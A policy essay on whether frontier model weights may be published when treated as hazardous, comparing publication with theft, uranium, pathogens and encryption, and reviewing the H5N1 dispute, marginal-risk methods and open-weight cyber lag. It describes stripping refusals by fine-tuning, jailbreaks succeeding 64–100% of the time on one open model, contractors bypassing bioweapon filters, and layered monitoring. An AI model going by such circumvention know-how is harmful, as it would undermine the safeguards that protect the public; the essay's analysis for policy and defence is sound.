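# Whether Developers May Publish Frontier AI Model Weights If the Weights Are Treated as Hazardous

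## What model weights are and how publishing them could count as proliferation

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, has billions of them, stored in files that can be copied like any others. Most developers of the strongest models keep these files secret. Some publish them, and anyone with enough computing power can then download the model, run it and change it. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether to limit publication once a model can help with serious harm, such as a large cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Some hold that weights should be controlled because of the harm they enable, not only protected as company secrets. On this hazardous-material view, publishing the weights of a dangerous model is a form of proliferation because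 it spreads a dangerous capability to people who did not have it.

### What the weights do

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software turns each token into a list of numbers, combines those numbers with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. In training, the software compares these probabilities with real text and adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct token more likely. After an enormous number of adjustments, the weights contain all the model's abilities, from grammar to organic chemistry, without anyone having written those abilities in by hand.

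In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US policy research organization, explained why the weights are so valuable to a thief. Producing them takes huge amounts of computing power and data, along with methods that developers keep secret. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using the weights takes far less. A thief needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the layers, but might be able to work it out from the weights. These prices are old, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one matters more than the exact figures, because an outsider who gets the weights avoids nearly all of the expense.

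Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning changes how the model behaves at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model to summarize patient notes, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing questions about explosives.

### What an owner gives up by publishing

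The developer that trained a model and holds its weights can let the public use it in two ways. Under hosted access, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and users send in text and get text back without receiving the weights. In an open-weight release, or publication for short, the developer posts the weights for the public to download.

The difference matters because publishing the weights can leave a model without its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful acts. Some safeguards are in the weights, because owners train their models to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. The published file doesn't include those programs, and although it does include the trained refusals, a new holder can fine-tune them away.

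Hosted access lets the owner monitor use. In plans from October 2024 that remain on its policy page, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, described four layers of protection:

- access rules that vary with the type of user
- classifiers (smaller models that sort text into permitted and forbidden) reading prompts and answers as they pass
- slower checks afterwards for anything the classifiers missed
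- a rapid response whenever someone finds a jailbreak, meaning a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic reported on misuse of Claude that it had disrupted over the previous nine months, including cyberattacks, state surveillance and biological research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Such a report can cover only the misuse that the company noticed. A developer can't monitor misuse of published weights even to that extent, because the model runs on other people's machines.

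The owner of a hosted model can also block requests, and can block more of them for some users than for others. In the system card for its mid-2026 release, Anthropic (2026) presented Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, and gave the model's powerful capabilities as the reason. The two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters, and Mythos 5 is available only to invited users. An owner could not maintain this arrangement after publishing the weights, because everyone who downloaded them would have the unfiltered version.

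People who download a model's weights can remove its trained refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, counted thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. These are copies of published models from which someone has deliberately stripped the refusals. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests. Safety training can also be weakened by accident. *Beyond the Binary*, a longer report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), cites research in which well-meaning users did this while fine-tuning a model for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

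Keeping weights private also lets a developer correct mistakes. A few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw, obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which they could use for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic's own monitoring performed poorly. The route stayed open for several weeks, and the company learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. But it then contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, and nobody had taken the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their use of the model.

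Finally, an owner that publishes its weights permanently loses the ability to recall them. It can take down its own download page, but not the copies that others have made and passed on. A license can forbid harmful uses, but enforcing it is harder. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's published models even though the license explicitly prohibited it.

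### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and much of the training code. An outsider can run and alter such a model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what data it was trained on. People often call published models "open source", but open-source software comes with its source code, so anyone can read how it works, rebuild it and improve it.

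*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into seven components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions an owner gives a model), operational controls and records, and the people who do the work. An owner can open each component to a different degree. The paper criticizes policymakers for failing to distinguish between them, citing the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which roughly equates "open source" with "open weight".

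The weights are the component that matters for proliferation, because publishing them lets outsiders run the model, even though it tells them little about how the model was made. A rule against dangerous "open source AI" could therefore be both too broad and too narrow. It could burden developers who publish a description of their training data, which helps outsiders scrutinize a model but does not let them run it. It could also exempt a release of the weights alone, on the ground that such a release is not truly open source.

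### Why owners lock the weights up

Owners have a commercial reason to guard their weights. The weights embody most of what they spent, and a competitor who obtained them could sell the same service without paying for training. RAND wrote that this motive had always existed, and that another was emerging because future models might pose risks to national security, which would give the wider public an interest in keeping weights secure too. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press accounts of leaks from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in 2024.

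RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to define five levels of security for weights, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the one before. The scale is now widely used, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to it in the version that took effect on July 8. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks its developer should be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". For a model that could replace the few specialists able to design a new weapon of this kind, Anthropic suggests security at roughly RAND's level 4. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic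 does not promise to meet them unconditionally on its own.

Actual security lags behind. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* story of December 4 in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Level 3 is enough to keep out criminal gangs, but not hackers working for a capable state. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic had excluded state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws from the scope of its current safeguards.

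An owner would use the same security measures to protect model weights for commercial reasons as for public safety, so the measures alone do not show which reason the owner is acting on. The difference matters when the owner considers publishing the weights. A company may give up its own trade secret if it decides that free distribution will win more customers than secrecy would. That is a business decision, and it is the shareholders who would have grounds to complain. But securing the weights for public safety protects people outside the company, and the company cannot waive that protection on their behalf.

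Some observers doubt that the public-safety reason carries much weight inside the companies. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending on security does not match their warnings about risk. Others suspect that the companies talk about danger to keep free competitors off the market. In July 2026 Anthropic denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models, after people accused it of wanting one to protect its business. These suspicions are a good reason to ask for evidence of danger from someone other than the owner, but they do not show that the danger is absent, since a company can profit from a true warning.

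### The argument from theft to publication

If the public-safety reason is sound, it seems to reach further than theft. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If strangers stole the weights of a sufficiently capable model, they would endanger the public, because they could use the model without safeguards.
2. Publication gives strangers the same thing that a thief would get.
3. The danger does not depend on whether the owner agreed to hand the weights over.
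4. So the public-safety reason for keeping weights secret is also a reason to limit their publication.

In a 2024 report on the theft of model weights, RAND remarked that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, and that the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

Defenders of open release mostly dispute premise 1, the claim that strangers with the weights would endanger the public. The premise covers only "sufficiently capable" models, so much depends on how capable that is. Nobel and colleagues mention one of the small harms on record, WormGPT, a tool that criminals built on the published model GPT-J to write malware and phishing emails. But as of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues, who favor limits, had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They reasonably add that this is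 weak evidence of safety while capabilities keep rising. A defender of release can also grant that a model is dangerous but deny that strangers gain much from having it, if they can already get similar help elsewhere.

A bolder reply is that wide access makes the public safer on balance. Technology companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Its example is biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense takes years even in the best case. The example is strong for biology but has little bearing on software, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours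 of finding it, so the answer to premise 1 may differ from one capability to the next.

Premise 2, that publication hands over the same thing as theft, is open to question because an owner can alter the model before publishing it, while a thief takes it as it stands. The owner could, for instance, try to erase hazardous knowledge from the weights, although Özcan and colleagues note that critics say such techniques either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around. Publication also reaches different recipients. A state that steals weights will probably keep them to itself, leaving everyone else exposed to the model but unable to use it, whereas publication gives the model to defenders as well as attackers.

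Supporters of limits can use that last point to argue against publication. If current security stops criminal gangs but not capable states, as the *Financial Times* story suggests, then secrecy now keeps the weights mainly from criminals and amateurs. Publication would help those groups much more than it would help a state that could have stolen the weights anyway.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 3 as a statement about danger. The usual comparison is with nuclear material or a lethal pathogen, since giving either away does not make it safer. Objections at this step tend to concern the government's authority, because the owner's speech or property rights may limit what it can do about even a real danger.

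Even if all the premises are true, they provide only a reason to limit publication, which the benefits of publication might outweigh. The argument also does not establish who should impose the limits. It applies only to some models, because publishing weights counts as proliferation only when the model has a dangerous capability that the people who download it previously lacked. Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025, and the hazardous-material view gives no reason to restrict the great majority of them.

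Positions on publishing model weights fall into roughly four groups. Some people want no limit, leaving each owner to decide alone, which Özcan and colleagues describe as the existing practice. Some would let owners publish unless tests show the model is too dangerous; Anthropic asks for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Others would require owners to get a government license before publishing the strongest models. A few would ban publication outright. US officials were reportedly considering a different kind of ban in July 2026, which would have stopped American companies from using Chinese open-weight models but left the weights online for everyone else. Anthropic objected that the people likely to misuse such models are seldom legitimate American businesses.

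## Comparing weights with controlled materials and withheld research

Publication and theft differ in who gets the weights and how much warning everyone else has, though the argument for limiting publication treats the two as equivalent. These differences make publication more dangerous than theft in some ways and safer in others.

### Theft and publication

A thief is usually a single hostile party that will probably keep the weights to itself, whereas publication gives them to every hostile party at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for US national security policy, argues that if a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, publishing its weights might be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower. Its reasoning is that rival states can deter each other with threats of sabotage, but terrorists are harder to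 predict and deter.

On the other hand, publishing a model also gives it to defenders. A hospital can use a published model to find its own weak points before an attack, which it can't do if the attacker's model was stolen rather than published. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who oppose most limits on release, point to earlier programs that find software flaws automatically, which have been freely available for years and became standard defensive tools. But sharing a model helps only defenders who have the staff to use it, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

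Publication also helps outside researchers, whereas theft does not. They can study a published model in ways that hosted access seldom allows. This is a weaker argument for publication, because an owner can give chosen researchers deep access without giving it to everyone.

An owner that plans to publish a model's weights can also warn software makers and health authorities in advance, or let them use the model first, whereas a company may not discover a theft for months. Publication has this advantage over theft only if the owner allows time for these steps.

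Publication is worse than theft when a few people could do enormous harm with a model and defenders could not respond quickly, but it may be better than theft when defenders can use the model as fast as attackers can. The leading critics of limits accept that the two events are of the same kind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) list the release of an open-weight model and the theft of a secret one as examples of a sudden spread of capabilities. They call such events shocks, which may or may not lead to harm, and want society to prepare for both release and theft.

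### Uranium, pathogens and encryption

The comparison with hazardous materials holds better for some materials than for others. People who favor limits usually compare weights to enriched uranium and dangerous pathogens, while opponents prefer to compare them to encryption software, which the US government once controlled as a munition.

| | Enriched uranium | Dangerous pathogens | Encryption software | Frontier model weights |
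|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few states can make it | Some occur in nature, and many laboratories hold samples | Any good programmer can write it from a published method | Few companies can train a model at the frontier |
| Copying | Impossible | Samples multiply, given a laboratory and some skill | Nearly free | Nearly free, though the files are large |
| Ordinary uses | Reactors | Vaccines and medical research | Banking, shopping, private messages | Almost any work with text or code |
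| What else an attacker needs | A bomb design and the means to build and deliver it | Skill, equipment and a way to spread the disease | A crime to conceal | Chips to run the model, and whatever the particular attack takes |
| Recovery | Inspectors can count it and remove it | Laboratories can destroy samples, but nobody can recall an outbreak | None | None |

Uranium is a poor comparison for model weights. Governments can control uranium because it is scarce and physical. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how officials track shipments and measure quantities before and after transit, and how an American program helped to contain unsecured stocks after the Soviet Union collapsed. Nobody can track and contain a file in this way. Kapoor and Narayanan note that even uranium control has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

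Hendrycks and colleagues compare weights with a bioweapon "cookbook", which anyone can use forever once it is public. This comparison treats weights as dangerous information, which can be controlled effectively only before the first public copy. They compare AI chips, not weights, with uranium, since chips are physical objects that few companies can make. But controls on chips can't make up for a release of weights, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

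Pathogens are a closer match to model weights because they multiply and legitimate researchers need them. They are also hard to keep count of. In 2014, US government laboratories reported finding vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier.

Weights differ most from either material in what else an attacker needs. A lethal virus is dangerous by itself, while a model that gives advice about viruses is dangerous only to the extent that someone can act on that advice. Kapoor and Narayanan list what a biological attacker would still have to obtain, including materials, specialized equipment and practical laboratory skill. Each gives the authorities a chance to step in, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. A cyberattacker needs much less beyond the model, often just a computer and a target. In this respect, weights are more like a hazardous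 material in cybersecurity than in biology, although the worst biological attack would kill far more people.

The cookbook comparison is also flawed, because it makes weights sound too harmless. Unlike a cookbook, a capable model can answer a user's questions and work out why their last attempt failed.

### How the United States relaxed its encryption controls

Encryption software is the closest match to weights in how easily it spreads. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that the US government put cryptographic software on its Munitions List under the Arms Export Control Act, which meant exporting it required a license. Officials argued that strong encryption would let criminals communicate beyond the reach of the police. They proposed compulsory back doors and investigated one programmer for releasing encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption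 method on T-shirts.

The government then loosened its controls in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's less restrictive controls. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export most retail encryption products, however strong, after a single technical review. It also allowed people to post freely available source code online if they notified the government. Embargoed countries remained off limits. Kapoor and Narayanan credit both court rulings and executive action for the change. The best-known court case was Daniel Bernstein's free-speech suit. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and commerce.

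Critics of limits on weights take the encryption controls as a warning, because the government predicted harm, burdened useful software for years and eventually gave up. The critics are right that software controls are hard to maintain and that their burdens can be easy to underestimate. But encryption mostly protects its user. While it can make a criminal harder to catch, a criminal could use a capable attack model to injure people directly. The encryption episode is therefore better evidence about whether controls can last than about whether any particular model is safe to publish.

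Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a precedent that lies in between. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill that would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covers only people who knowingly aid a crime. If the law treated weights the same way, an owner that published a model to win customers or help researchers would not be breaking the law, even if a terrorist later used the model.

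### The dispute over the bird flu experiments

If weights are dangerous information, the closest precedents are cases in which scientists decided whether to withhold results. Mark and Scher describe an early success. From 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard held back papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One of these papers reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. Secrecy helped because few people knew the result and the Germans couldn't learn it from anyone else.

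The bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012 was messier. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Fouchier's team used genetic engineering and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret, and found that as few as five mutations were enough to let it spread through the air.

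The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert panel, to review them. Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) notes that the board had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) described the recommendations as non-binding and promised that the government would work on a way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. The editors agreed to consider cutting the papers only on that condition.

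Over the next few months the case for cutting them weakened. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 led to a letter from 22 scientists and officials in 11 countries calling for full publication. The teams revised their papers, and one of the researchers explained that the airborne virus had killed ferrets only when the team put it directly into the nose or windpipe. Science News' *Second of two blocked flu papers released* suggested that one line in Fouchier's original manuscript might have caused the whole controversy. The board also saw new evidence from the field that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains.

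At the end of March the board voted again. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some corrections (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation against influenza. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse. They also doubted that its benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

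Another, practical reason for the change was that the government had not found a secure way to share the missing details. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that they "couldn't make redaction work" and that no agency was willing to take the job on. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 21, both with the full experimental details.

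The Dutch government had also required Fouchier to get an export license before publishing, under European rules meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He applied under protest and received the license on April 27. His employer sued, and in 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court held that making the virus airborne was a practical goal, so the exemption for basic research did not apply, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. An American virologist objected that export licenses were meant for tangible things on a list. In July 2015 an appeal court annulled the ruling because Fouchier already had his license and so had nothing to sue over. *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*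 (2015) notes that this left the main question undecided.

The board first planned to give the details only to trusted people, but the plan failed because nobody could arrange this. The obstacle is much smaller for AI models because a model's owner can arrange something similar through hosted access. Withholding weights therefore need not deprive the public of the model, though researchers who want to alter it or run it on private data still lose something.

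The board's second vote is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that experts will settle such questions. Eighteen informed people read the same manuscripts and heard the same classified briefing, and a third of them disagreed with the rest about whether one paper was dangerous. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) acknowledges that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". It lists four features of flu research that may justify restricting how scientists communicate it:

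- The research produces a strain that could do substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Countermeasures are unavailable, limited or vulnerable.
- Misuse would take little further information, and only skills, technology and materials that are easy to get.

The board thought one of these features could sometimes be serious enough to decide the matter. The list works fairly well for weights if "strain" is replaced with "capability". Countermeasures come faster in software than in biology, but a model that can break into software needs little else to do harm, while an attacker using a model to make a biological virus still needs a laboratory. The board also suggested delaying publication until countermeasures were ready, which an owner could do with weights too.

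It also advised looking for danger early in a project instead of waiting for a finished manuscript. Later US policies on dangerous pathogens do this by reviewing research before the government pays for it. As Epstein explains, these policies cover only government-funded work. AI policies with the same limit would miss the private companies that train most frontier models.

### The 2025 dispute over non-proliferation

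Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small rogue states by tracking advanced chips, protecting weights and requiring safeguards on models that the public can use. The security they propose is meant to withstand well-funded terrorist groups and insiders who might leak weights out of conviction, but not superpowers. They argue that security strict enough to stop superpowers would take years and drive out many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.

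They grant that publishing weights has clear benefits and can help safety research, but they object to a commitment to publish regardless of the risks. They worry about the loss of safeguards and monitoring. They also worry that people could train a published model on virology papers to make it more useful for weapons, or improve it in ways the original testers did not foresee. They propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. They are wary of licensing, because good practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up. Instead, they would presume developers partly responsible when someone uses their systems to cause major harm. This would be a heavy burden for a developer that published its weights, since it could not add better safeguards to copies other people already had.

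Narayanan and Kapoor reject non-proliferation, in which they include a ban on open-weight models. They think it is unenforceable because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. Governments would have to become increasingly intrusive to keep the policy working.

They also think it would make society more fragile. If a few companies supplied every model, one flaw could expose all the products built on them, much as computer worms spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relied on keeping models scarce would also be badly prepared when one leaked. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. This includes better software security, early warning systems and tighter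 control of dangerous biological materials, all of which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

The fragility argument is strong against a government that relies on secrecy alone, but weaker against Hendrycks and colleagues, who say that non-proliferation is a temporary measure, meant to allow time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The two sides mostly disagree about how long it can work. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate a few months, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely. Hendrycks and colleagues give no figure, though their proposal needs one, because a few months is long enough to repair a good deal of software but far too short to prepare for a new disease.

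Kapoor and Narayanan accept some measures that give defenders time to prepare, such as testing models before release. They ask supporters of stronger action to say in advance where they would stop, and whether they would also restrict every new model or the movement of researchers. An agreement limited to expert-level virology meets this request better than a general call for control.

### Grounds for limiting an owner

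Even a workable limit needs a justification, because it restricts what an owner can do. People who favor limits usually cite harm to third parties, irreversibility and losses that the owner does not bear. These grounds often appear together but support different kinds of limit.

Harm to third parties is the most basic reason to restrict the release of weights. The victims of an engineered disease would never have agreed to the risk and could do little to avoid it. But somebody other than the developer would commit the harm, and Kapoor and Narayanan object that limits on release burden a tool's maker and its honest users instead of the attacker. Society does sometimes expect suppliers to take precautions. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Such duties are easiest to defend when the danger is grave and foreseeable, so this reason supports limits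 on particular models that have shown a dangerous capability.

It gives much less support to limits based on guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They apply this to forecasts of AI catastrophe, which they think have no sound basis. Their objection is weaker when tests find a specific danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the risk of bioweapons is real.

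An owner can publish a withheld model later but can't take back published weights. This irreversibility is a reason to wait when there is something to wait for, such as a test result or a software repair. By itself, though, it proves little, because publishing a harmless model is just as permanent. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to a patient who would have benefited from research that the model made possible.

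The remaining ground is that the owner may not pay for the damage. Suppose an owner expects to gain $50 million by publishing, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone will use the model to cause $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, twice the owner's gain, but an owner that bears none of it will publish anyway. Making the owner legally liable might not change its decision. If it has only $10 billion to pay with, its expected loss is $10 million, still less than its gain.

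The owner also ignores benefits that go to other people. If users who pay nothing would gain $200 million from the same model, publication becomes worthwhile again, and an owner that expected more profit from secrecy would be wrong to withhold it. Real cases don't come with such figures, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the probabilities. But the mismatch between the owner's interests and the public's doesn't depend on the exact numbers, so an owner's choice to publish or withhold a model is poor evidence of whether publication is safe.

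## Working out what publication adds to what is already available

When deciding whether an owner may publish a model, it is more useful to consider marginal risk, the risk that publication adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. Criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and thousands of published models. The possibility of misuse isn't enough to decide the question, because almost any capable model could help somebody do harm.

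### The marginal-risk method

The method for estimating marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from the way computer-security specialists analyze threats. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, traces the basic idea to an earlier policy brief, which urged people to judge open models against closed models or older technology. An assessor takes six steps:

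1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish what those attackers can already do without it.
3. List the existing defenses, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Measure what the model adds, given those tools and defenses.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

The threat has to be specific because "cyber risk" covers activities such as finding a flaw in a program, writing malware and sending fraudulent emails, which take different skills and meet different defenses. The attacker also has to be specified, because a state agency with its own hackers may gain nothing from a model that would greatly increase what a teenager can do.

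Kapoor and Narayanan, the critics of limits, both worked on the method, but its results can also count against a release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two threats and reached opposite conclusions. They judged that open models added little to automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had long had free tools for this, the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could search their own systems first. But they found that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but someone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share the model with people who had no skill. Many of these models ran on a laptop or even a phone, and the team saw no easy defense.

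The team also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said these six studies could not show an added risk on their own, but that this did not make them wrong. The incomplete analysis also did not show that the risk was low.

Newer evidence weakens the 2024 analysis's conclusion about software flaws. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. The 2024 analysis stated its assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense, so later readers know what to recheck. But an assessment made for one generation of models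 can't be carried over to the next.

The result also depends on the baseline. A new model may add a lot to what people can do with a search engine but almost nothing to what they can do with last month's best open model. An owner choosing between publication and hosted access should compare those two options. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted access is safe, since users can sometimes get around its safeguards. The stronger those safeguards are, the more publication adds. In simulated tests reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published the comparison for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so it would be useful for someone else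 to repeat the test.

Kapoor and colleagues did not intend the method as a complete rule for release. It provides no way to weigh added risk against benefits, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### Experiments on what a model adds

Researchers have since turned the fourth step into experiments. In a human uplift trial, one group attempts a task with a model and a control group attempts it without one. The difference between their results is evidence of what the model adds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which deals with open-weight models, treats these trials as a direct measure of marginal risk, alongside automated tests and expert probing.

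*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one of the largest trials so far, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and 67 experts graded them. The researchers split the vague idea of "uplift" into separate, testable criteria. Some results met or came close to the threshold for action, most notably for radiological attacks. Before wider deployment, the developer added safety training aimed at those weaknesses and updated its content filter.

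An owner planning to publish could not rely on the same remedy, because others could run the model without the filter and undo the training. The trial is also limited because a written plan is much easier to produce than a weapon, so a model that improves plans may help less with actual attacks. This limit applies to hosted models too.

Recruiting hundreds of people takes time. Owners often compare models on automated tests instead, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss.

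### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

If the owner of a frontier model keeps its weights private, someone else may publish a comparable model within months, so publishing the weights adds to what is already available only until then. Several groups have measured how long this usually takes.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed models at cyberattacks. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it tested V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. It then found earlier closed models that had performed about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

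Part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could solve 18 of them, while eight required an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

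The institute also tested the models on simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model.

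AISI puts the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. It gives less weight to the network results because they come from fewer tests and because a model that stalls may be bad at long plans rather than at hacking. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

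Comparing models only by ability leaves out price. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised rates and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Publishing a model that is no more capable than an older closed one can therefore still help people who want to attack many targets.

The study matched open models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. It drew no conclusion about whether open models would make the same jump as quickly. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put another Chinese model well below the newest closed ones. But by late September, according to Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3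 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 slightly further back, at a level closed models had reached before Mythos Preview appeared, so by that measure open models had not yet made the jump.

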